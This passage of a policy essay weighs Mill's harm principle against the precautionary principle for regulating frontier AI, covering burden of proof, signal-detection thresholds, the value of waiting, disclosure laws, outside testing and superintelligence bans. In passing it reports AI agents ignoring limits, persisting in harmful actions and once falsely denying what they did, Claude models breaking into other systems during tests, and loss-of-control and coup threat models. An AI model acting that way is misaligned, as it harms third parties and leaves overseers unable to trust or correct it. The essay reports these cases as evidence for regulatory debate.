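Although METR saw extensive private data for the November review, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic kept from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.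 She wants outside investigators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it.

Loss of control is therefore a case of Knightian uncertainty, though not of complete ignorance. Well-informed people can judge that today's models are less dangerous than more capable ones would be, but they can't say by how much.

### What restraint might cost

Restricting AI by mistake would also hurt people, and researchers have now measured some of AI's benefits. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI did not lead to more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common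 with AI, but a difference of that size could easily have been due to chance.

A critic of precaution can fairly cite the trial to show that delaying a medical AI could harm patients, but it is weak evidence against delaying a frontier model. The trial tested a narrow system for reading breast X-rays, which hospitals could keep using even if every company stopped training general-purpose models. A pause would prevent or postpone the benefits of models that don't exist yet. Those benefits may be enormous, but their probability is as unknown as that of a catastrophe. In the evidence above, the closest thing to a measured benefit from frontier models is their help in finding flaws like those in PHP before attackers do.

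Restraint might also let rivals take the lead, and researchers have estimated how close some of them are. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run or modify the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these models, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

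If the leading companies stopped and their rivals kept up the same pace, the rivals would match today's public models within months. The true lead is probably longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Rivals might also slow down without a leader to learn from, or speed up if they saw a chance to win.

None of this gives *q*, the probability in earlier examples that a pause would lead a rival to cause a catastrophe. The gap in months measures how soon a rival could build a similar model, not how careless the rival would be or whether it would join an agreement to stop. An official who dismisses extinction because nobody can calculate its probability should therefore be just as wary of the claim that a pause would let someone worse cause a disaster. There is better evidence that a rival could catch up than that a model could overpower humanity, but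 the rival's model would still have to be dangerous to cause the catastrophe.

### Which of these dangers are definite

The four readings of Mill's word "definite" give different results for these dangers.

| | Highly probable | Measurable | Specific | Supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further break-ins by AI agents | Yes | Roughly, in fixed conditions | Yes, to the owners of the systems | Yes |
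| An epidemic from a weapon made with AI's help | Unknown | Not usefully | Yes, to the public | For some steps |
| Loss of control that kills most people | Unknown | No | Yes, to everyone | For the early steps only |
| A rival's catastrophe during a pause | Unknown | Only the rival's delay | Yes, to everyone | For the rival's ability to catch up |

On the reading of the harm principle defended earlier, "definite" requires only an identifiable interest or duty and grounds for thinking that the conduct endangers it. Break-ins by agents easily meet that standard, so Mill's principle already allows a state to make developers isolate their tests properly. A model that gives novices real help with a dangerous pathogen also meets it if its safeguards are poor. Requiring harm to be measurable would be too narrow, because the principle would then cover stolen passwords but leave out epidemics.

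Loss of control meets only part of the test. Agents have ignored limits, persisted in harmful actions and, in at least one case, falsely denied what they had done. There is no comparable evidence that a model has pursued power for its own ends, or that any model could keep power against organised human resistance. This lack of evidence is a reason to treat the danger as not yet definite. But that reason depends heavily on what today's models can't do, and a more capable model could remove it before testing of the previous one is finished.

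## Who must prove what, and what each mistake costs

When nobody can prove either that an activity is dangerous or that it is safe, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose experts agree only that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, and the law sets the limit at 5%. The government can't show that the chance is above 5%, and the company can't show that it is below 5%, so the company may proceed if the burden is on the government and must stop if the burden is on the company.

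### Mill's presumption and Wingspread's

In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill cited the ordinary practical rule that "the burthen of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty", much as the accuser has to prove guilt in a murder trial. He complained that defenders of male authority refused him the benefit of this rule. He thought they should have to prove their case beyond all doubt, because they opposed freedom and because they wanted to treat one group of people worse than another. Only the first reason would apply to a safety law that treated all AI companies alike, so the passage doesn't commit Mill to demanding proof beyond doubt for such a law.

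In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill extended the presumption against legal interference to conduct that affects other people, and held that "a merely constructive or presumptive injury" does not justify interfering. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, saw no grounds for this. He replied in *The Principles of Political Economy* that the presumption of injury only has to be strong enough to outweigh the direct and indirect harm of coercion. Under Sidgwick's version, the state needs less evidence to impose a light burden than a heavy one. Mill treated the sale of poisons the same way.

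The Wingspread statement puts the burden on the proponent of an activity. Critics such as Harris and Holm have taken this to mean that a company must prove with certainty that its product is safe, which would halt progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because the proponent only has to show safety up to some threshold, just as an opponent would have to show harm up to some threshold if the burden were on them. Sachs, for example, would require chemical manufacturers to show that their products pose no *significant* risk.

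The misconception is understandable, because some campaigners have asked for certainty. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate committee in 2002 that society should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this is a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. However, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself requires bans or even a reversed burden of proof.

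The standard of proof matters as much as the burden. In the opening example, the company could go ahead if it only had to show that the risk was below 25%, while the government could stop the company if it only had to show that the risk was above 0.5%. Under those standards, the company would be freer when the burden of proof is on the company.

### Who has a reason to investigate

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks. The encyclopedia reports Arcuri's point that companies have a reason to study their products if they must show them to be safe, but may deliberately avoid studying them if the law treats them as safe until someone proves otherwise. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (Arcuri, 2007) argues that precaution therefore stimulates learning about a technology and does not halt it. Arcuri would have the two sides share the burden.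 Those who want to regulate an activity would have to offer some evidence, though not conclusive, that it might do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponent would have to provide certain information to get approval.

This arrangement suits AI because developers hold most of the evidence. They have the models, the training records and the results of their own tests, and outsiders such as METR see only what the developers show them. If a damaging test result could lead to restrictions but a missing one could not, a developer would have a reason not to run the test.

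If a company must prove that its models are safe, it has a reason to choose tests they will pass. Kaivanto notes that when researchers who are not independent game the research, the evidence becomes worse at distinguishing harmful products from harmless ones. It would be better for developers to supply the records and access, and for someone independent to design some of the tests and judge the results.

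Mill could accept this division more easily than a full reversal. A duty to supply evidence resembles his poisons register, and the state would still have to make the case for stopping the company. If a company refused to supply that evidence, the state could fairly count the refusal against it, because otherwise refusing would be the company's best strategy.

### False alarms and misses

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. A **false alarm** restrains a safe activity, and a **miss** permits a dangerous one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, respectively, when the starting hypothesis is that the activity is harmless. Unless the evidence improves, a regulator can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other. Similarly, antivirus software that blocks more suspicious files will stop more viruses but also block more harmless files.

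Scientists usually guard against false alarms, because a false claim can mislead later research. In many fields they report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time. They use the same 5% threshold whether the suspected effect is a rash or a fatal disease. A regulator can't sensibly use one threshold for both. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch between the fixed thresholds of science and the needs of policy.

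### The signal-detection model

Kaivanto replaces the fixed threshold with one from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell a signal from noise. The model needs three inputs:

- the probability that the activity is harmful, before the latest evidence comes in
- the costs of restraining it and of permitting it, both if it is harmful and if it is harmless
- how well the evidence distinguishes harmful activities from harmless ones

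The first two inputs give the threshold:

threshold = (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss)

"Extra" means compared with the right decision in the same circumstances. The regulator should restrain the activity if a harmful activity is more than that many times as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence.

In the training run used earlier, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 1000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% before testing, the odds that the model is safe are 19 to 1, and the threshold is 19 × 100/1000, or 1.9. The government should stop the run if the test result is more than 1.9 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A result of exactly that strength would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 9.1%, the break-even probability. If a miss cost ten times as much, the threshold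 would fall to 0.19, and the government should stop the run unless the result was more than about five times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

The calculation also includes dangers that restraint creates. Suppose that stopping the run would bring an expected loss of 50 by helping a careless rival, whether or not the company's model was dangerous. The loss from a false alarm would then be 150, the loss from a miss would be only 950 greater than the loss from restraint, and the threshold would rise from 1.9 to 3.

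#### Red, amber and green

If the threshold is so low that practically no test result could clear the activity, the regulator should restrain the activity at once, without waiting for the result. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If the threshold is so high that practically no result could condemn the activity, the regulator should give it a green light. In the amber zone between these two, the regulator should wait and monitor, because the evidence could settle the decision either way.

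The size of the amber zone depends on how good the tests are. The table compares a test little better than chance with a moderately good one, using the bell-shaped distributions and small tolerance for surprise from Kaivanto's illustrations.

| How often the test scores a dangerous model above a safe one | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% of the time | Threshold below 0.57 | 0.57 to 1.75 | Above 1.75 |
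| 76% of the time | Threshold below 0.043 | 0.043 to 23 | Above 23 |

With the poor test, the training run gets a green light at a threshold of 1.9 and a red light at 0.19. Two ministers who disagreed only about how bad the catastrophe would be could therefore reach opposite decisions, and practically no test result would change either's mind. With the better test, both thresholds are in the amber zone, so both ministers would have a reason to look at the result. Kaivanto expects that when the public stops trusting science, even small disagreements about how bad each mistake would be will similarly lead some people to demand an end to AI development and others to demand an end to all restrictions.

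### The innovation principle

Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an *innovation principle*, which calls for the European Union to fully assess and address how its policies affect innovation. In its weak form, as Kaivanto interprets it, the principle requires regulators to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Some American advocates defend a much stronger form that lets companies experiment freely unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

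Kaivanto argues that the weak innovation principle is compatible with weak precaution because they apply at opposite ends of the same scale. Under weak precaution, a regulator should not delay a red light for lack of certainty when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. The weak innovation principle applies the same rule to a green light when a false alarm would be far worse than a miss. The strong forms conflict because their supporters refuse to trade safety, or innovation, for anything else, which in the model amounts to treating one of the two errors as infinitely bad.

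The argument works, but mainly because both weak principles have become reminders to count all the costs. Kaivanto accepts that nobody would need precautionary principles if scientists and policy makers all reasoned explicitly with probabilities and costs, but he concedes that interest groups would fight over the numbers. An AI company and a safety campaigner could both endorse the model and still disagree about every training run because they would use different numbers.

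### What deep uncertainty withholds

For the gravest AI dangers, nobody has a reliable starting probability to put into the model, and the consequences of a mistake are unclear too. Kaivanto points out that people can use a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended number of ways, so nobody can list all the possible restrictions and the consequences of getting each one wrong. He concludes that the model can't justify putting such systems in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test a product under supervision, on a small scale and for a limited time. It can justify a sandbox for a particular application, such as a diagnostic tool in a few hospitals, because the limits reduce the harm a miss could do.

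It is also hard to tell how good the tests are. To find out how often a test scores dangerous models above safe ones, researchers need examples of both. They can deliberately train models with known flaws, but nobody has a model known to be capable of overpowering humanity.

Even a range of probabilities can settle some cases. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, and the costs are 100 and 1000 as before, the threshold is 9.9 at the low end of the range and 0.4 at the high end. A result ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model would justify restraint anywhere in that range, and a result three times as likely to come from a safe model would justify permission. A result between the two thresholds, which better tests would produce less often, leaves the question open, and the burden of proof then decides it. Under Mill's presumption the company could go ahead, and under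 Wingspread's it would have to stop.

### The value of waiting

A government can sometimes do better by postponing a decision, because a reversible choice has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher identified in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls this "quasi-option value" and emphasises that it depends on learning, so delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

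Suppose a company wants to build a model that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, with the same payoffs as before. A year's delay reduces the payoff by 20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 | 45 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and build only if the model is safe | 0.95 × 100 − 20 | 75 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and then build | 45 − 20 | 25 |

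Learning the truth is worth 50, because it removes a 5% chance of losing 1000. After subtracting the loss from the delay, waiting is worth 30 more than building now. But waiting a year without learning anything is worse than building now, so a moratorium without a research programme would be a poor policy in this example, even though it looks more cautious.

The research doesn't have to be perfect. If the tests missed a tenth of dangerous models, the value of waiting would fall from 75 to 70. Waiting would still be better than building now as long as the tests wrongly flagged fewer than about 26% of safe models as dangerous.

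The government doesn't need to know the probability of catastrophe either. If a year is enough to learn the truth, waiting is better than building now whenever the probability is above 2%, and better than never building whenever it is below 80%. A government that knew only that the probability was between 1% and 20% would therefore have a strong case for waiting. Waiting would be worth 10 less than building now if the true figure was 1%, but 180 more if it was 20%. The OECD likewise says that waiting can be worthwhile even when the probabilities are unknown, because people may learn more about them.

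These figures suit a finished model awaiting release better than one nobody has trained yet. Before a training run, researchers would have to spend the year on smaller models or better tests, and would be much less likely to learn the truth. The value of waiting can also be small compared with other considerations. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

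### When delay is itself irreversible

In one sense every delay is irreversible, because nobody can get the time back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that postponing oil drilling in Alaska by five years permanently deprives people of the use of that oil during those years. He therefore thinks irreversibility calls for special precautions only when the loss is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but not serious enough to call for them.

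An AI company that loses a few months of profit suffers a permanent but limited loss. If patients die because a useful model arrives a year late, that loss is permanent and serious, and it should be counted among the losses from delay. In the worked case, waiting to learn the truth is worthwhile unless the losses from delay exceed 50. If each year of delay caused a loss of 20 and the research took two years, waiting would be worth 55, still more than building now. If the research took three years, waiting would be worth only 35, less than building now.

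It also matters who waits. In the debate on climate change, people who favored waiting to learn more usually wanted governments to postpone regulation while emissions continued. Judge Richard Posner replied that modest cuts now would give governments the option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. Similarly, a government that waits for more evidence before restricting the publication of model weights loses options as companies publish, because each publication is permanent. It would keep more options open by making companies wait to publish.

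Sometimes both choices could do irreversible harm. For example, a careless rival might cause a catastrophe during the year's delay. If the chance of that catastrophe is q, and building now would prevent it, waiting to learn the truth is worth 75 − 1095q. Building now is better if q is above about 2.7%.

Nobody has a reliable figure for q, so this argument against delay also depends on who has to prove what. Arcuri's reasoning suggests asking for evidence from whoever can most easily get it. The company knows most about its own model, but a government with intelligence services may know more about a foreign rival. Even good evidence that the rival is careless wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to show that building first would stop the rival from causing the catastrophe.

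## What each principle would permit in AI law

Mill's harm principle and the precautionary principle would both permit most light regulation of AI companies, such as a duty to report accidents. They differ on whether the state may have the power to stop a company that has not yet hurt anyone.

The table compares four standards. Strict Mill is the literal reading of "probability of damage", under which the state may impose a serious restraint only with evidence that the conduct will probably hurt others. This is stricter than the reading of "definite risk" defended earlier, but many opponents of AI regulation seem to hold something like it. The extended harm principle is the amendment described earlier, under which evidence for each main step towards a grave and irreversible harm can justify a light, temporary restraint. The other two are weak and strong precaution, in the senses used earlier.

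| Measure | Strict Mill | Extended harm principle | Weak precaution | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too little |
| Records of dangerous uses | Yes, if honest users lose little | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, but too little |
| Outside testing | Yes, if it is quick | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a step towards a licence |
| Liability and insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too late for a catastrophe |
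| Blocking a release | Only if harm is probable | If there is evidence for each main step | Yes | Required until the company shows safety |
| Waiting period or capability limit | No | A short wait for testing | Yes | Required |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | Not on present evidence | Yes | Required, unless the ban might also cause a catastrophe |

Weak precaution permits every measure in the table but requires none of them.

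### Reports and registers

Most American laws on frontier AI require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

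The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations.

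Mill could accept a reporting duty, as he accepted the poisons register, because it places little burden on an honest company and leaves it free to carry on. Supporters of precaution have a further reason to accept one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The paper presents SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence for later laws. Mandated transparency also has support from some who are usually wary of regulation. A report from the AEI, a free-market think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

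The weakness of SB 53 is that each company designs its own plan, so the state mostly learns about the dangers the company decided to look for. Incident reports also come after the incident, which is too late if the first incident is a catastrophe.

A closer equivalent of the poisons register would require a company to check the identity of anyone who wants expert help with dangerous pathogens, and to record what that person asked. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud-computing companies, which would have to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The burden depends on how much the register covers. A buyer of arsenic gave his name and purpose, but a person's conversations with a chatbot may reveal illnesses, debts and political opinions. Mill's defence of the register would not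 extend to a record of everything that everyone asks.

#### Whether the state laws will survive

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating it anyway, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and it has contested every federal attempt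 to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed either proposal.

The harm principle doesn't forbid Congress to override state AI laws, because doing so frees companies from restraints. But Mill wanted to spread power widely and centralise information, which favours letting states experiment while a federal office collects their reports. Weak precaution rules out the argument that Congress should override state laws because states should wait for proof of danger. It doesn't rule out the more reasonable argument that fifty different sets of rules would cost too much.

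### Testing by outsiders

Several American proposals call for outsiders to test developers' models. Amodei's plan of November 2026 calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. It would also require companies to admit resident evaluators with "roughly employee-like access", as Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

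Mill allowed the state to require sanitary precautions and protection for workers in dangerous jobs, and the state needs inspections to find out whether companies have complied. Resident inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant. An AI model can injure strangers before anyone sells access to it, as the Claude models did when they broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This is enough to justify inspecting the developer's precautions, although a strict follower of Mill might object to testing a model that the company has no plans to sell, because the argument that "trade is a social act" would not apply.

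A test restrains a company more if the company has to wait for it. A two-week wait resembles Riley's officer holding the walker until the walker has heard the warning. If the agency has only enough staff to test two models a year, the waiting list limits how many companies can compete, even though nobody voted for such a limit.

Companies can also agree to outside scrutiny voluntarily. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The harm principle gives no grounds for objecting to a voluntary accord, but the precautionary principle does, because a careless company can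 ignore a promise or never make one. Stanton quotes Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

### Paying for the damage

Liability leaves a company free to act but makes it pay for the harm it does, so of all the measures, liberals accept it most easily. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes a directive the European Commission proposed to make it easier to sue AI companies. It would have presumed some companies to be at fault unless they could prove they had taken proper care. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. A broader directive on defective products, which covers software and does not require the victim to prove fault, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. In the United States, a House Democrat published a draft bill in October to help people sue AI developers, according to Law360's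 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Some critics of precaution would rely mainly on measures like these. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with most problems as they appear. He warns that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never come about. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that regulators cannot manage the risks of generative AI in advance because they can't list them. The technology keeps adapting, and people use it in complex settings that nobody fully understands. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Instead of general rules for all models, she recommends rules for particular uses, insurance, and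 ways of compensating victims.

Howell is right that no regulator can prevent a harm that nobody has thought of. Rules for particular uses also suit many ordinary dangers. A health ministry can set an accuracy standard for a diagnostic tool far more easily than a general AI office can set a safety standard for a model. But some of the gravest dangers fall outside any use that a ministry supervises, such as a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen or an agent escaping during training, before any customer has used it. Howell's argument from ignorance also gives no reason to disregard a danger that testers have already found.

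Thierer's method of trial and error depends on society surviving its errors, and compensation depends on someone being able to pay. Neither condition holds for the largest disasters, as Nozick's argument showed. For smaller accidents, compulsory insurance also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

### Power to block a release

If the state does nothing, a company that needs a licence must wait, but a company that the state only has the power to block may go ahead.

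In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a disaster such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets companies release their models but requires them to explain how they manage the risks.

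The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate plan that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

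A strict reading of Mill's principle would permit the government to block a model that would probably help someone kill people. The extended harm principle would also permit this when nobody can state the probability, provided that tests support each main step, as in the earlier pathogen example. The Senate plan could satisfy either standard, depending on what "unsafe" means. A strong precautionary rule would require a licence for every frontier model, and would refuse one even to a model that had passed every test anyone knew how to run if the company still could not show that it was safe.

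#### Tokson's maximin argument

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) used the maximin rule to support SB 1047. He argued that policy makers should follow this rule when a technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that their principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments already act on dangers they can only estimate, such as pandemics.

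The reply is good, but maximin is a poor way to support SB 1047. The bill would have made a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible, and under maximin that reduction doesn't count as a benefit, as the example of imperfect tests showed. If the worst outcome included the bill's costs, maximin would even have favoured doing nothing. To defend basic safety requirements, Tokson needs a rule such as Γ-maximin.

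Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: developers build an AI more capable than humans, they fail to align it, and it displaces us. He argues that each step has some precedent. AI already beats people at many tasks, some systems have pursued the wrong goals, and invasive species have driven native ones extinct. Separating the steps is useful because it shows where evidence is missing. But invasive species compete with natives for food and territory, and we can't use their record to estimate how often software that people built and can still modify would displace us. Multiplying such rough estimates also compounds their errors, as in the earlier epidemic example.

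### Waiting periods and capability limits

A legislature could also slow the whole industry. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. He also wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

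A strict follower of Mill would reject both measures, because they would restrain companies even without evidence against their models. The extended harm principle would permit a wait of two or three months, since the restraint is light and agents have already ignored limits and, in one case, falsely denied doing so. The wait gives evaluators time to examine a model before a mistake in it can spread to later ones, and it ends on a known date. If every leading company has to wait equally, none of them loses much to the others. A general limit on the speed of progress is a much heavier restraint and harder to justify, because it also delays models that evaluators have examined and found harmless. Mill opposed reducing the number of beer-houses for a similar reason.

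OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and to require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies could develop models freely between limits, but would bear the burden of proving their safeguards adequate before passing the next one, as strong precaution requires.

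The harm principle allows companies to agree voluntarily to limit how well their models score at predicting text. A law imposing that limit would stop companies from passing a score that is not itself a danger. One model might predict text better than another without being more useful to a terrorist, and a company might make a model more dangerous without improving its score. The extended harm principle would let the state use the limit to decide when a model needs closer testing, but the state would still need evidence from those tests to stop the company.

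### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the strictest proposal that has wide support. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

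The prohibition on superintelligence is strong precaution with two conditions for lifting it, the second of which is public support. Mill would have disliked that condition if it let a majority forbid an activity merely because it disapproved. A better reason to require public support is that it could roughly substitute for the consent of the people at risk, which no company can obtain individually. Neither version of the harm principle yet justifies the prohibition, because there is evidence for only the early steps towards a loss of control that kills most people. Evidence for the later steps might come too late to use, which supporters of the prohibition regard as a reason to reject the harm principle's standard. They concede that stopping would be costly for industry and financial markets, but think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

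Anyone applying strong precaution must again consider the careless rival, since a ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Under Steel's consistency test, the case for a ban is stronger if the ban is international and countries can verify that others are obeying it.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to address existential risks. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that has expanded beyond the environment to cover any such risk. They connect it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. On this view, a state is already violating its obligations if it leaves the danger of extinction unregulated because nobody can calculate that danger.

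Many international lawyers would dispute the first step. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, and the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle its status in a case about hormones in beef. Even if the obligation exists, it doesn't specify which measure a state must adopt, so a government could claim to have met it with a law like SB 53. The right to life also protects patients who might die without a future medicine, so it can't by itself determine whether a ban or a lighter rule is right. Druzin and co-authors complained that existing laws did not address human extinction directly. This is less true now, because the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models.

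### Who would hold the power

A state that can block models could use that power for purposes other than safety, as Mill warned about preventive powers in general. In early 2026, the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A licensing requirement for frontier models would have given the government another way to pressure the company.

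Critics also fear that a few large companies would benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company can use regulation to keep out competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic already has resident evaluators and a waiting period and would need to change less than a rival if Congress required them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has often faced this accusation for supporting regulation.

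A company's motive does not determine whether a rule is good, though, and the capture argument is stronger against some rules than others. SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small start-up is exempt from most of them, but a licence that required $50 million of tests would be a real barrier. Capture is also more likely if the established companies design the tests or lend the agency its experts, so it matters who runs the tests, which was one of the main disputes in the Senate talks.

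Leaving developers alone could concentrate power too. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and a company that used AI to improve its own AI might pull far ahead of the rest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group that controlled the systems, such as the leaders of a company or government, would no longer need their cooperation.

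The liberal worry is therefore a better argument about how to regulate than about whether to regulate. The Senate plan's right of appeal to a federal court would help, and so would the well-defined procedure Amodei demands to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Several independent testers would be harder to capture than one. A legislature could also have one agency collect the evidence and another body decide whether to block a release. Disclosure carries the least danger, because it informs the public about both the companies and the government while giving officials little power. Strong precaution offers fewer of these protections. If a company must prove its model safe and nobody has defined "safe", officials can refuse permission without giving a reason that a court could check.

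### Publishing model weights

Openly releasing a powerful model's weights is the hardest case for all four standards because it is irreversible, useful to many people, and similar to publishing a book. Researchers can study an open model closely, hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and people in poorer countries can adapt one without asking permission. Open release also counteracts the concentration of power, since nobody can cut off a user who has a copy.

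Governments have mostly allowed developers to release open-weight models. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised that the evidence then available did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them for new dangers. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

#### Whether weights are speech

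Mill defended the freedom to publish opinions almost without limit, but not in every setting. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where it amounts to inciting an attack. On this reasoning, a paper explaining how a model works deserves protection even if some readers have bad intentions.

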